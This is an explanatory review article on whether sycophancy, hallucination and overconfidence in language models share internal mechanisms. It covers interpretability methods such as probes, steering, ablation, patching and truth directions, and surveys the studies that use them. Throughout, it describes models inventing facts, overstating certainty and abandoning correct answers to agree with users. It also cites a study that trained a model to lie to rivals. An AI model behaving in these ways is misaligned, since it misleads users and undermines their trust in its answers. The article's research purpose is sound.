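# Do sycophancy, hallucination and overconfidence share internal mechanisms in language models?

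## The three failures and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Three of their well-known failures are inventing facts (hallucination), expressing more certainty than their accuracy justifies (overconfidence), and agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy). Researchers can now examine the internal workings of many such models, and some are asking whether these failures come from the same internal processes or only appear related in the models' behavior.

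One exchange can contain all three failures. In this invented example, a user asks when Edwin Tarrow, an obscure Victorian bridge engineer, was born. The true date, 3 March 1841, survives in a single parish register. The model answers "14 June 1838" and says it is 99% certain. The user replies, without giving a reason, that Tarrow was surely born in 1845. The model apologises and agrees.

### Three failures that can occur separately

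The June date is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Birthdays make good examples because they can't be worked out from other facts about a person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

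Definitions of "available evidence" vary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which are unsupported by the material supplied with the question, from extrinsic ones, which are unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. A true sentence can be an intrinsic hallucination if a model adds it to the summary of a document that doesn't support it.

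Overconfidence is expressed or implied certainty higher than the model's actual rate of being right. It has to be judged over many answers, because even a model that is right 99 times in 100 will still be wrong once. If a model states 99% confidence in each of a thousand obscure birth dates and gets fifty of them right, it is overconfident.

The retreat to 1845 is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, giving way to or flattering a user at the expense of what the model would otherwise say is true or good. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less well grounded, less independent or less likely to correct errors. A change of answer is not enough by itself. If the user had pasted in a photograph of the parish register, moving to the date it showed would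 have been reasonable.

The three failures can occur separately. If the model in the story had written "perhaps June 1838, but I'm guessing, one chance in fifty", the date would still be invented, but the stated doubt might be about right. A model that predicts football results with 95% certainty and gets 60% of them right is overconfident, but it hasn't made up any facts. And a model can call a dull poem superb to please its author without getting any fact wrong or being too certain of one.

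Sycophancy about facts is harder to separate from hallucination. Suppose a model answers 6 when asked for 18 − 12, then agrees with a user who believes the answer is 5. Its final answer is plausible and false, so a grader who saw nothing else could label it a hallucination. That answer would read the same whether the model lacked the right answer or abandoned it. To exclude ignorance as an explanation, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. By that standard, the Tarrow exchange is a poor test of sycophancy because the model had no right answer to abandon.

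### Facts, opinions and praise

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours. The kind just described is *factual sycophancy*, which *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines as changing a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. If $c$ is the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the truth, factual sycophancy occurs when $y = c$ but $c \neq y^*$. When all three match, the agreement is genuine.

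*Opinion sycophancy* concerns questions with no checkable answer, as when a model adjusts a policy recommendation to match the politics the user has just stated. Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that sycophantic agreement is often called opinion sycophancy, even though their own examples are sums and simple facts.

*Praise* is also distinct because it is aimed at the person or the work. A model may call a user's argument brilliant and then reject its conclusion, or agree without a compliment. How much praise is too much depends on who receives it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out that congratulations for adding 5 and 5 may suit a child but would be flattery for a mathematics professor.

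Research on sycophancy covers factual claims more often than opinions or flattery. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they covered, sometimes placing one paper in several categories. Of these, 44 covered open capitulation on verifiable claims, 30 open agreement with opinions, and 12 open praise or flattery. An unqualified claim about "sycophancy" therefore most likely concerns capitulation on facts. Whether it also holds for the other kinds is an empirical question, which other studies address.

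### Stated confidence, token probability and calibration

Confidence also comes in more than one form. Verbal confidence is the certainty a model states in words or numbers, such as "99% certain". The other common measure comes from the way the model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

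$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. If a date takes three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the date has probability 0.18. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which here is about 0.56.

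These numbers need not match the stated one. "99% certain" is itself a string of tokens, and the model can write it after a date to which it gave a probability of 0.18. Token probability also reflects wording as well as belief, because the probability of a single date is divided between versions such as "14 June 1838" and "June 14th, 1838". It depends on the preceding text too, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) distinguishes the contexts in which a researcher might read the score for the same answer.

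One way around the wording problem is to compare meanings. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute how widely the probability spreads across the groups. They call this semantic uncertainty. It is high if ten samples give ten different birthdays, and zero if they all give the same birthday in different words. They contrast it with verbal uncertainty, which is the doubt an answer leaves in a listener. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves more doubt than "Bournemouth".

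Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

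If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.3. If those are all the answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.3. If the model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, this second bin has no gap, so the ECE falls to 0.15.

ECE uses the absolute value of the error, which hides its direction, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can score the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) caution in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result also depends on the choice of bins. They also note that a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad.

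To measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, evaluators use AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the positive cases are right answers, and cases are ranked by the model's confidence. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is also very overconfident.

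### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the parts that researchers inspect. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. With normalisation steps left out, layer $l$ makes two additions:

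$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \mathrm{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream works like a running total, where each part of the model adds its output without erasing earlier contributions. Researchers can therefore examine how much any one part contributed to the total.

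Each layer has many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token, and copies a transformed version of that information into the current position. When the model in the Tarrow exchange repeats "1845", one or more heads must have carried that number forward from the user's message, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions.

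The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with a pattern of input weights and one of output weights. When the residual stream resembles a neuron's input pattern, the neuron becomes active and adds its output pattern to the stream. Researchers often compare this to a memory with keys and values. For example, when the feed-forward part receives a vector that represents a person's name, it outputs something the model learned about that person.

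Individual neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A leading explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as directions that overlap slightly. Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it runs, and a direction is a line in the space of those activations along which some property varies.

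A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{j} a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Each entry $f_j$ is a feature, and $a_j$ measures how strongly it is present. The autoencoder learns these features without predefined labels. A researcher labels each one afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most, and may decide that it stands for apologies or for unfamiliar names. The label is a guess until someone changes the feature and sees the expected effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires this test for any scientific use of such features.

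### Reading a model and changing it

Researchers study these parts either by reading activations without changing them or by altering activations and observing what the model does.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher might run a thousand true and a thousand false statements through a model, record the residual stream $h$ at the end of each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information correlated with truth, but the model may not use that information. The probe could also be detecting something other than truth, such as length if the true statements happened to be shorter. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that probes, unlike sparse autoencoders, need examples labelled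 in advance.

A difference-in-means direction needs labels too, but no fitting. The researcher collects one set of examples that show a behaviour, $D^+$, and another set that lack it, $D^-$, and subtracts the average activations:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. Then $w$ is (2, 0), and only the first number matters. The method finds the average difference between the two sets of activations, but it cannot show which difference between the examples produced it. If every sycophantic example also contains an apology, the direction will partly represent apologising.

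Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the other way. In the toy case, $\alpha = 0.5$ moves an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 1). If the model then agrees with users more often, the direction can cause agreement, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when no one adds it. Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare between papers because the directions can differ in length. Ji and colleagues first scale their direction to length 1, whereas the plain difference above is not rescaled.

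Ablation silences a component or removes a direction to see what depends on it. For a component, the researcher may set the output to zero or to its average. For a direction, the usual step subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, with $\hat{w}$ standing for $w$ scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Setting the first number to zero turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). If the behaviour disappears after a removal like this, it depended in some way on the removed part. The part may still have contributed even if the behaviour survives, because other parts may have taken over its role. Removing a component also doesn't reliably show what it does, since removing one that the model needs to write sentences at all will eliminate sycophancy along with everything else.

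Patching copies activations from one run into another to find which components cause a difference in output. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate the effect of a specific component on a model's prediction. For the Tarrow exchange, a researcher could run the conversation twice, once with the user insisting on 1845 and once with the user only asking the model to repeat the date. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first made the model keep its answer of 1838, that would be evidence that the head helps cause the model to give in. The effect would have been shown only for that pair of prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on how researchers build the contrast, how large a piece they copy and how they score the behaviour.

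Researchers combine such interventions to try to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. These methods all require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers mostly work on open models, whose developers have published the weights.

### Why a common cause would matter

There are reasons to suspect a shared mechanism. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters, whose preferences shape many assistants in post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), may favour answers that agree with them. Training could therefore have rewarded both confident invention and easy agreement. But behaviours with the same origin in training can still depend on different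 mechanisms inside the model.

Whether the three failures share a mechanism affects how engineers can fix and detect them. If all three came from a weak internal signal of what is true, strengthening that signal could reduce them all, and a single monitor reading it could warn of all three. If the causes were separate, engineers would need several repairs and several monitors. For example, a detector built to find missing knowledge would miss cases where a model had the right answer and dropped it to please the user. Repairing one failure could also worsen another. A model trained to be less confident might stop claiming 99% certainty about Tarrow's birthday but become easier to talk out of the birthdays it knows.

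## What would count as a shared mechanism

The claim that two failures share a mechanism can mean at least five things:

1. The same components are active. The attention heads or neurons that stand out in one failure also stand out in the other.
2. The components write the same direction. Whichever heads or neurons are at work, they add the same direction to the residual stream.
3. One change affects both failures. Silencing a head or removing a direction, for example, alters how often each failure occurs.
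4. Both failures depend on one upstream signal, such as how familiar a name is, but go wrong at different later steps.
5. One training pressure, such as a reward for pleasing answers, produced both.

Each claim needs its own evidence.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds two numbers, and one head adds (1, 0) when a user's claim is false and (0, 1) when a question contains an unfamiliar name. The head is active in both cases but writes in two unrelated directions, so a later layer can respond to one and ignore the other. If no later layer uses what the head writes, the head has no effect on either failure. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a real example, in which agreement on opinions involves many of the same heads as agreement on facts but a nearly perpendicular direction.

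Now suppose that head 3 adds (1, 0) when a user applies pressure, and head 9 adds (1, 0) when a name is unfamiliar. Sycophancy and hallucination then share a direction but no head, so silencing head 3 would affect only sycophancy. The shared direction may also affect the output in only one of the two failures, if later layers respond to it when a user disputes an answer but not when the model gives a date.

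A single change can affect both sycophancy and hallucination even when they share no heads or directions. If sycophancy depends on (1, 0) and hallucination on (0, 1), subtracting (1, 1) from the activations reduces both. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found something similar for two kinds of agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering towards disagreement cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed two opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Yet the activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely separate sets of directions, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.32 for random splits of the same data. The steering vector affected both kinds because it overlapped equally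 with each set.

Two failures can depend on the same upstream signal even when that signal is correct. Suppose a model computes a familiarity score between 0 and 1 for every name, and correctly gives Edwin Tarrow a low score of 0.3. One later step lets the model answer whenever the score is above 0.2, so it invents a birthday for him. Another step adds 0.6 to the score to produce the stated confidence, so the model states 90% confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would stop the model from inventing this birthday, but it would still be overconfident about the names it does answer. If instead the score were wrong and the later steps were sound, correcting the score would fix both failures.

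Shared components can also act after the point where the error enters. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions and added a user's opinion in favour of a wrong option. In a control run, they left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct letter changed. Attention heads from layer 17 onwards helped to produce the new letter in both runs, and their effects in the two runs were closely correlated (0.85). In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Silencing a small set of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. Studying only the late heads would therefore correctly show that honest and sycophantic answers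 share components, but would miss where the error enters.

A common training cause implies even less about a model's internal structure. Training adjusts any parameter that helps to increase the reward. A reward for pleasing answers could strengthen the attention heads that carry a user's opinion and also weaken components elsewhere in the model that produce "I don't know". Conversely, two failures with different training causes could both depend on a general-purpose head that formed early in training.

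A claim that one training pressure produced both sycophancy and hallucination also needs evidence, namely measurements of each failure after each training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy this way in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' sycophancy scores before training on human preferences were already at least 92% of their scores after it, although researchers often attribute sycophancy to that training.

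### Overlap against chance

To look for shared components, researchers often rank a model's heads by importance for each of two tasks and count the heads that appear near the top of both lists. Some will do so by luck. If each list contains the top $K$ of $N$ heads, a head on one list has a $K/N$ chance of being on the other, so the expected number in common is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

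The number of attention heads that two tasks would share by chance depends on which layers the heads come from. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so two random lists of 32 heads would share one on average, and sharing eight would be eight times chance. But if both tasks draw their top heads only from the last eight layers, where the model settles on answers of every kind, there are only 256 heads to choose from. The expected overlap is then $32^2/256 = 4$, and sharing eight is only twice chance.

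Ratios to chance are also hard to compare across models. Pandey sets $K$ to the square root of $N$, rounded up, which keeps the expected overlap near one. Two identical lists would then overlap at about 14 times chance in a model with 208 heads, but about 71 times chance in a model with 5,120. The fraction of heads that the two lists share is a fairer comparison.

Even a correct chance baseline can be too low, because some components serve almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, one of their two extraction methods gave circuits that were barely task-specific: silencing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing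 another task's circuit. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

The overlap between circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 for different tasks under the same method, but only 0.23 for the same task under two methods. Lists of neurons can also be partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a procedure that selects only a few neurons may choose arbitrarily among correlated ones.

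A more demanding test runs one task's circuit on the other task and measures how much of the model's original behaviour it reproduces. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used this test in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and found that circuits for closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, worked well for each other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same kind of test because one task's circuit may support another even when the two share few connections. Counting shared parts can therefore understate sharing as well as overstate it.

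### Comparing directions

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and previously identified "truthful" directions. They took this to suggest that factual accuracy and resistance to deference have related but distinct mechanisms.

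That may be right, but a low cosine is weak evidence for it. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension alike, whereas activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

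Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the top of the fraction is $100 - 1 = 99$ and the bottom is $\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101} = 101$, so the weighted cosine is about 0.98. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so these probes almost always agree. For example, an activation of (10, 1) gets scores of 11 and 9, and an activation of (−10, 1) gets scores of −9 and −11.

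A high ordinary cosine can also be misleading. With the same variances, the directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 but a weighted cosine of exactly 0.

Real activations are at least as lopsided as this example. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data from Llama-3.3-70B effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. They also simulated five kinds of data and tested how well each cosine predicted a probe's performance on a new dataset. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% of the variation in performance for all five kinds, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1%. The weighted cosine was also the better predictor for their real probes.

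A high weighted cosine shows only that two probes give similar scores on one set of data. If sentence length dominated the variation in that data, two probes that had both picked up length would agree closely. Moderate ordinary cosines need a baseline too. When Pandey shuffled the labels before computing directions in six models, the 95th percentile of the resulting cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.4 between a sycophancy direction and a falsehood direction could therefore arise by chance.

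### When a probe fails to transfer

Researchers also train a probe on one failure and test it on the other. Poor results may seem to show that the two have no direction in common, but a small example shows why they don't. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks truth everywhere, while the second tracks truth in plain statements and its opposite when a user is applying pressure:

| | True | False |
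|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Under pressure | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the plain statements learns the direction (2, 4). Under pressure, it scores true statements −6 and false ones 6, for an AUROC of 0. Training on both rows gives (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. This common direction also separates the plain statements, but they can't distinguish it from other directions that do the same.

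*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports this result in a real model. A version of Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the secret in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked the two values almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true value and the rewarded answer were always the same, so the probe could have been tracking either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the input, since the prompt stated the secret. Even so, the first probe's low score did not show that the information was missing.

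A probe trained jointly on both kinds of data can also succeed without a shared mechanism. Suppose truth changes only the first of two activation values in plain statements and only the second under pressure. A probe along (1, 1) would then classify both correctly by combining two unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility for their own general truth direction, which classified many kinds of statement well but slightly worsened the model's factual answers when they steered with it. To establish a shared mechanism, researchers would have to show that the model uses the direction in both failures.

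### Controls for a claim of sharing

Researchers who silence the components that two failures share need to compare the effect with that of silencing other components. Using random components from the same layers can rule out that silencing any late head would have the same effect. The comparison set should also match in size and type, as in Li and Subramani's experiments, and ideally in how strongly the components write to the residual stream. Pandey silenced 24 heads in Mistral-7B that ranked highly for both sycophancy and false statements, and the log-odds between the model's two possible answers shifted by 0.45. Silencing the same number of random heads shifted them by only 0.01, but silencing random heads matched for strength shifted them by 0.31, so most of the apparent effect could have come from choosing strong heads.

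Two behaviors can share attention heads simply because the model uses those heads for many tasks. Pandey found that the heads used for sycophancy overlapped with those used for an unrelated task, judging sentiment or topic, at 4 to 7 times the chance rate. Overlap between sycophancy and hallucination would have to exceed that level, not just chance, to suggest a mechanism specific to those two.

For directions and probes, the equivalent check is to repeat the whole procedure on data that contain no real effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses shuffled labels and random directions that match the natural spread of the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests randomising the model's weights as well. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show what can happen without such checks. In a pilot with 52 conversations,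 their direction for giving in to a user had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find it, but 0.53, close to guessing, on held-out questions. In the full study, the same method scored 1.000 at detecting whether a user had pushed back, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

A probe should also outperform a classifier given only the question. If every question a model gets wrong mentions 2025, a probe that seems to detect what the model knows may be detecting the date instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem.

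A tendency to say "yes" can look like a shared mechanism. A model with this tendency will fail both a sycophancy test that counts "yes" to a user's false claim and a hallucination test that counts "yes" to an invented fact. Researchers can detect this by reversing the order of the answer options and by testing opposite claims. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that an earlier study couldn't separate a preference for the word "no" from reluctance to agree, because it worded its questions in only one direction. Buchan's model had a stable preference for books, since it agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often. The first result alone would have looked sycophantic.

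Finally, the questions need to match in difficulty, because hard questions can make several failures more likely at once. A model might hallucinate on 10% of 100 easy questions and 50% of 100 hard ones, and give in to users at the same rates. Even if the two failures are unrelated at each level of difficulty, they would coincide on about 26 of the 200 questions, whereas their overall rates of 30% would predict only 18. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controls for difficulty by scoring each question by how many of three other models solved it, then comparing only questions with equal scores. With this control, its method for estimating confidence beat the models' stated confidence by 0.05 in AUROC, down from 0.08 without it.

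## Internal signals of true and false

If the three failures share a mechanism, an obvious candidate is an internal signal of whether a statement is true. A model might invent a date because the signal is missing, overstate its confidence because its stated confidence doesn't depend on the signal, and give in to a user because the user's opinion outweighs the signal. To find this signal, researchers usually look for a *truth direction*, a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

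### How researchers find a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple templates to write thousands of true and false statements, some containing "not", about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. They kept to facts that their LLaMA-2 models had very probably learned, so that gaps in the models' training would not distort the results.

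Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide which activations to study. They prompted the model to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada as true or false, then replaced Chicago with Toronto in a second prompt. Copying activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run pushed the model towards "TRUE" when they were copied at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the statement, where the activations seemed to summarise the whole sentence. They then took the difference-in-means direction between the true and false statements.

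A direction found this way might represent how likely text is instead of whether it is true. Negated statements help distinguish the two, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and text probability correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities but at −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained only to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth conflicted. By contrast, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

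Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's judgements. They added it to the activations of false statements and calculated how far the model moved towards treating them as true:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The plus and minus signs mark true and false statements, and the star marks the result after steering. If $PD$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the false statements' $PD$ to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from plain and negated statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 on false Spanish translations. The direction from a logistic regression probe, a standard fitted classifier, had an effect of only 0.33, although it classified the translations about as accurately. A direction's classification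 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it influences the model.

One control weakens the causal result. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on the same statements, perhaps because true translations are also likely text. Tests on simple, uncontroversial statements also can't show whether a direction represents truth or what people commonly believe.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a direction could help even a model trained only to predict text, because true statements may tend to appear near other true statements. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property. It memorised individual facts quickly and only later developed a linear separation between true and false statements.

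### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used truth directions to change what a model writes. Their training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. While the model wrote its answer, they pushed the outputs of the best heads towards truth at every token:

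$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $x$ is a head's output, $\theta$ is the difference-in-means direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. For LLaMA-7B, they chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and scored its answers by multiplying a rating for truthfulness by one for informativeness. Truthfulness alone would be misleading because a model can achieve it by answering every question with "I have no comment", and stronger pushes made LLaMA-7B give that answer more often. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. When the researchers reused LLaMA-7B's directions on other sets of questions, its accuracy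 rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

Li and colleagues also found that probe accuracy in LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's written answers, and took this as a sign that the model holds information it doesn't use. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and random guessing would classify about half the answers correctly.

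The method also applies the same strength whether or not the model was about to make a mistake. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) warns that this can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and proposes adjusting the strength for each answer.

### Directions that change with layer, task and prompt

Marks and Tegmark mostly examined one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones (AUROC near 0). Activations this early may encode only that Paris and France go together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look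 as true as "Paris is in France". By the middle layers, the probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

Probes trained on easier tasks did worse on harder ones, and choosing a better layer didn't fix this. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore separated true from false, but along a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three.

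Even the wording of the prompt changed the truth direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statement. A low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, but in some layers probes trained on the bare statements also became much less accurate on the new prompts.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models answer questions. Probes transferred between sets of factual questions such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but often failed elsewhere, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper's conclusion that there is no universal geometry of truth goes further than this evidence, since failed transfer doesn't rule out a common direction.

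### Five kinds of truth and sycophantic lying

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" is that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work almost everywhere to some that work for one kind of statement. They tested it mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with true and false examples of five kinds of truth:

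| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

They also built a dataset of what they call sycophantic lying. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine, and recorded its answers. Then they repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who stated a preferred answer. In a sycophantic example, the user preferred a different answer from the model's original one, and the model switched to it. The matching honest example had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer, and the model kept it.

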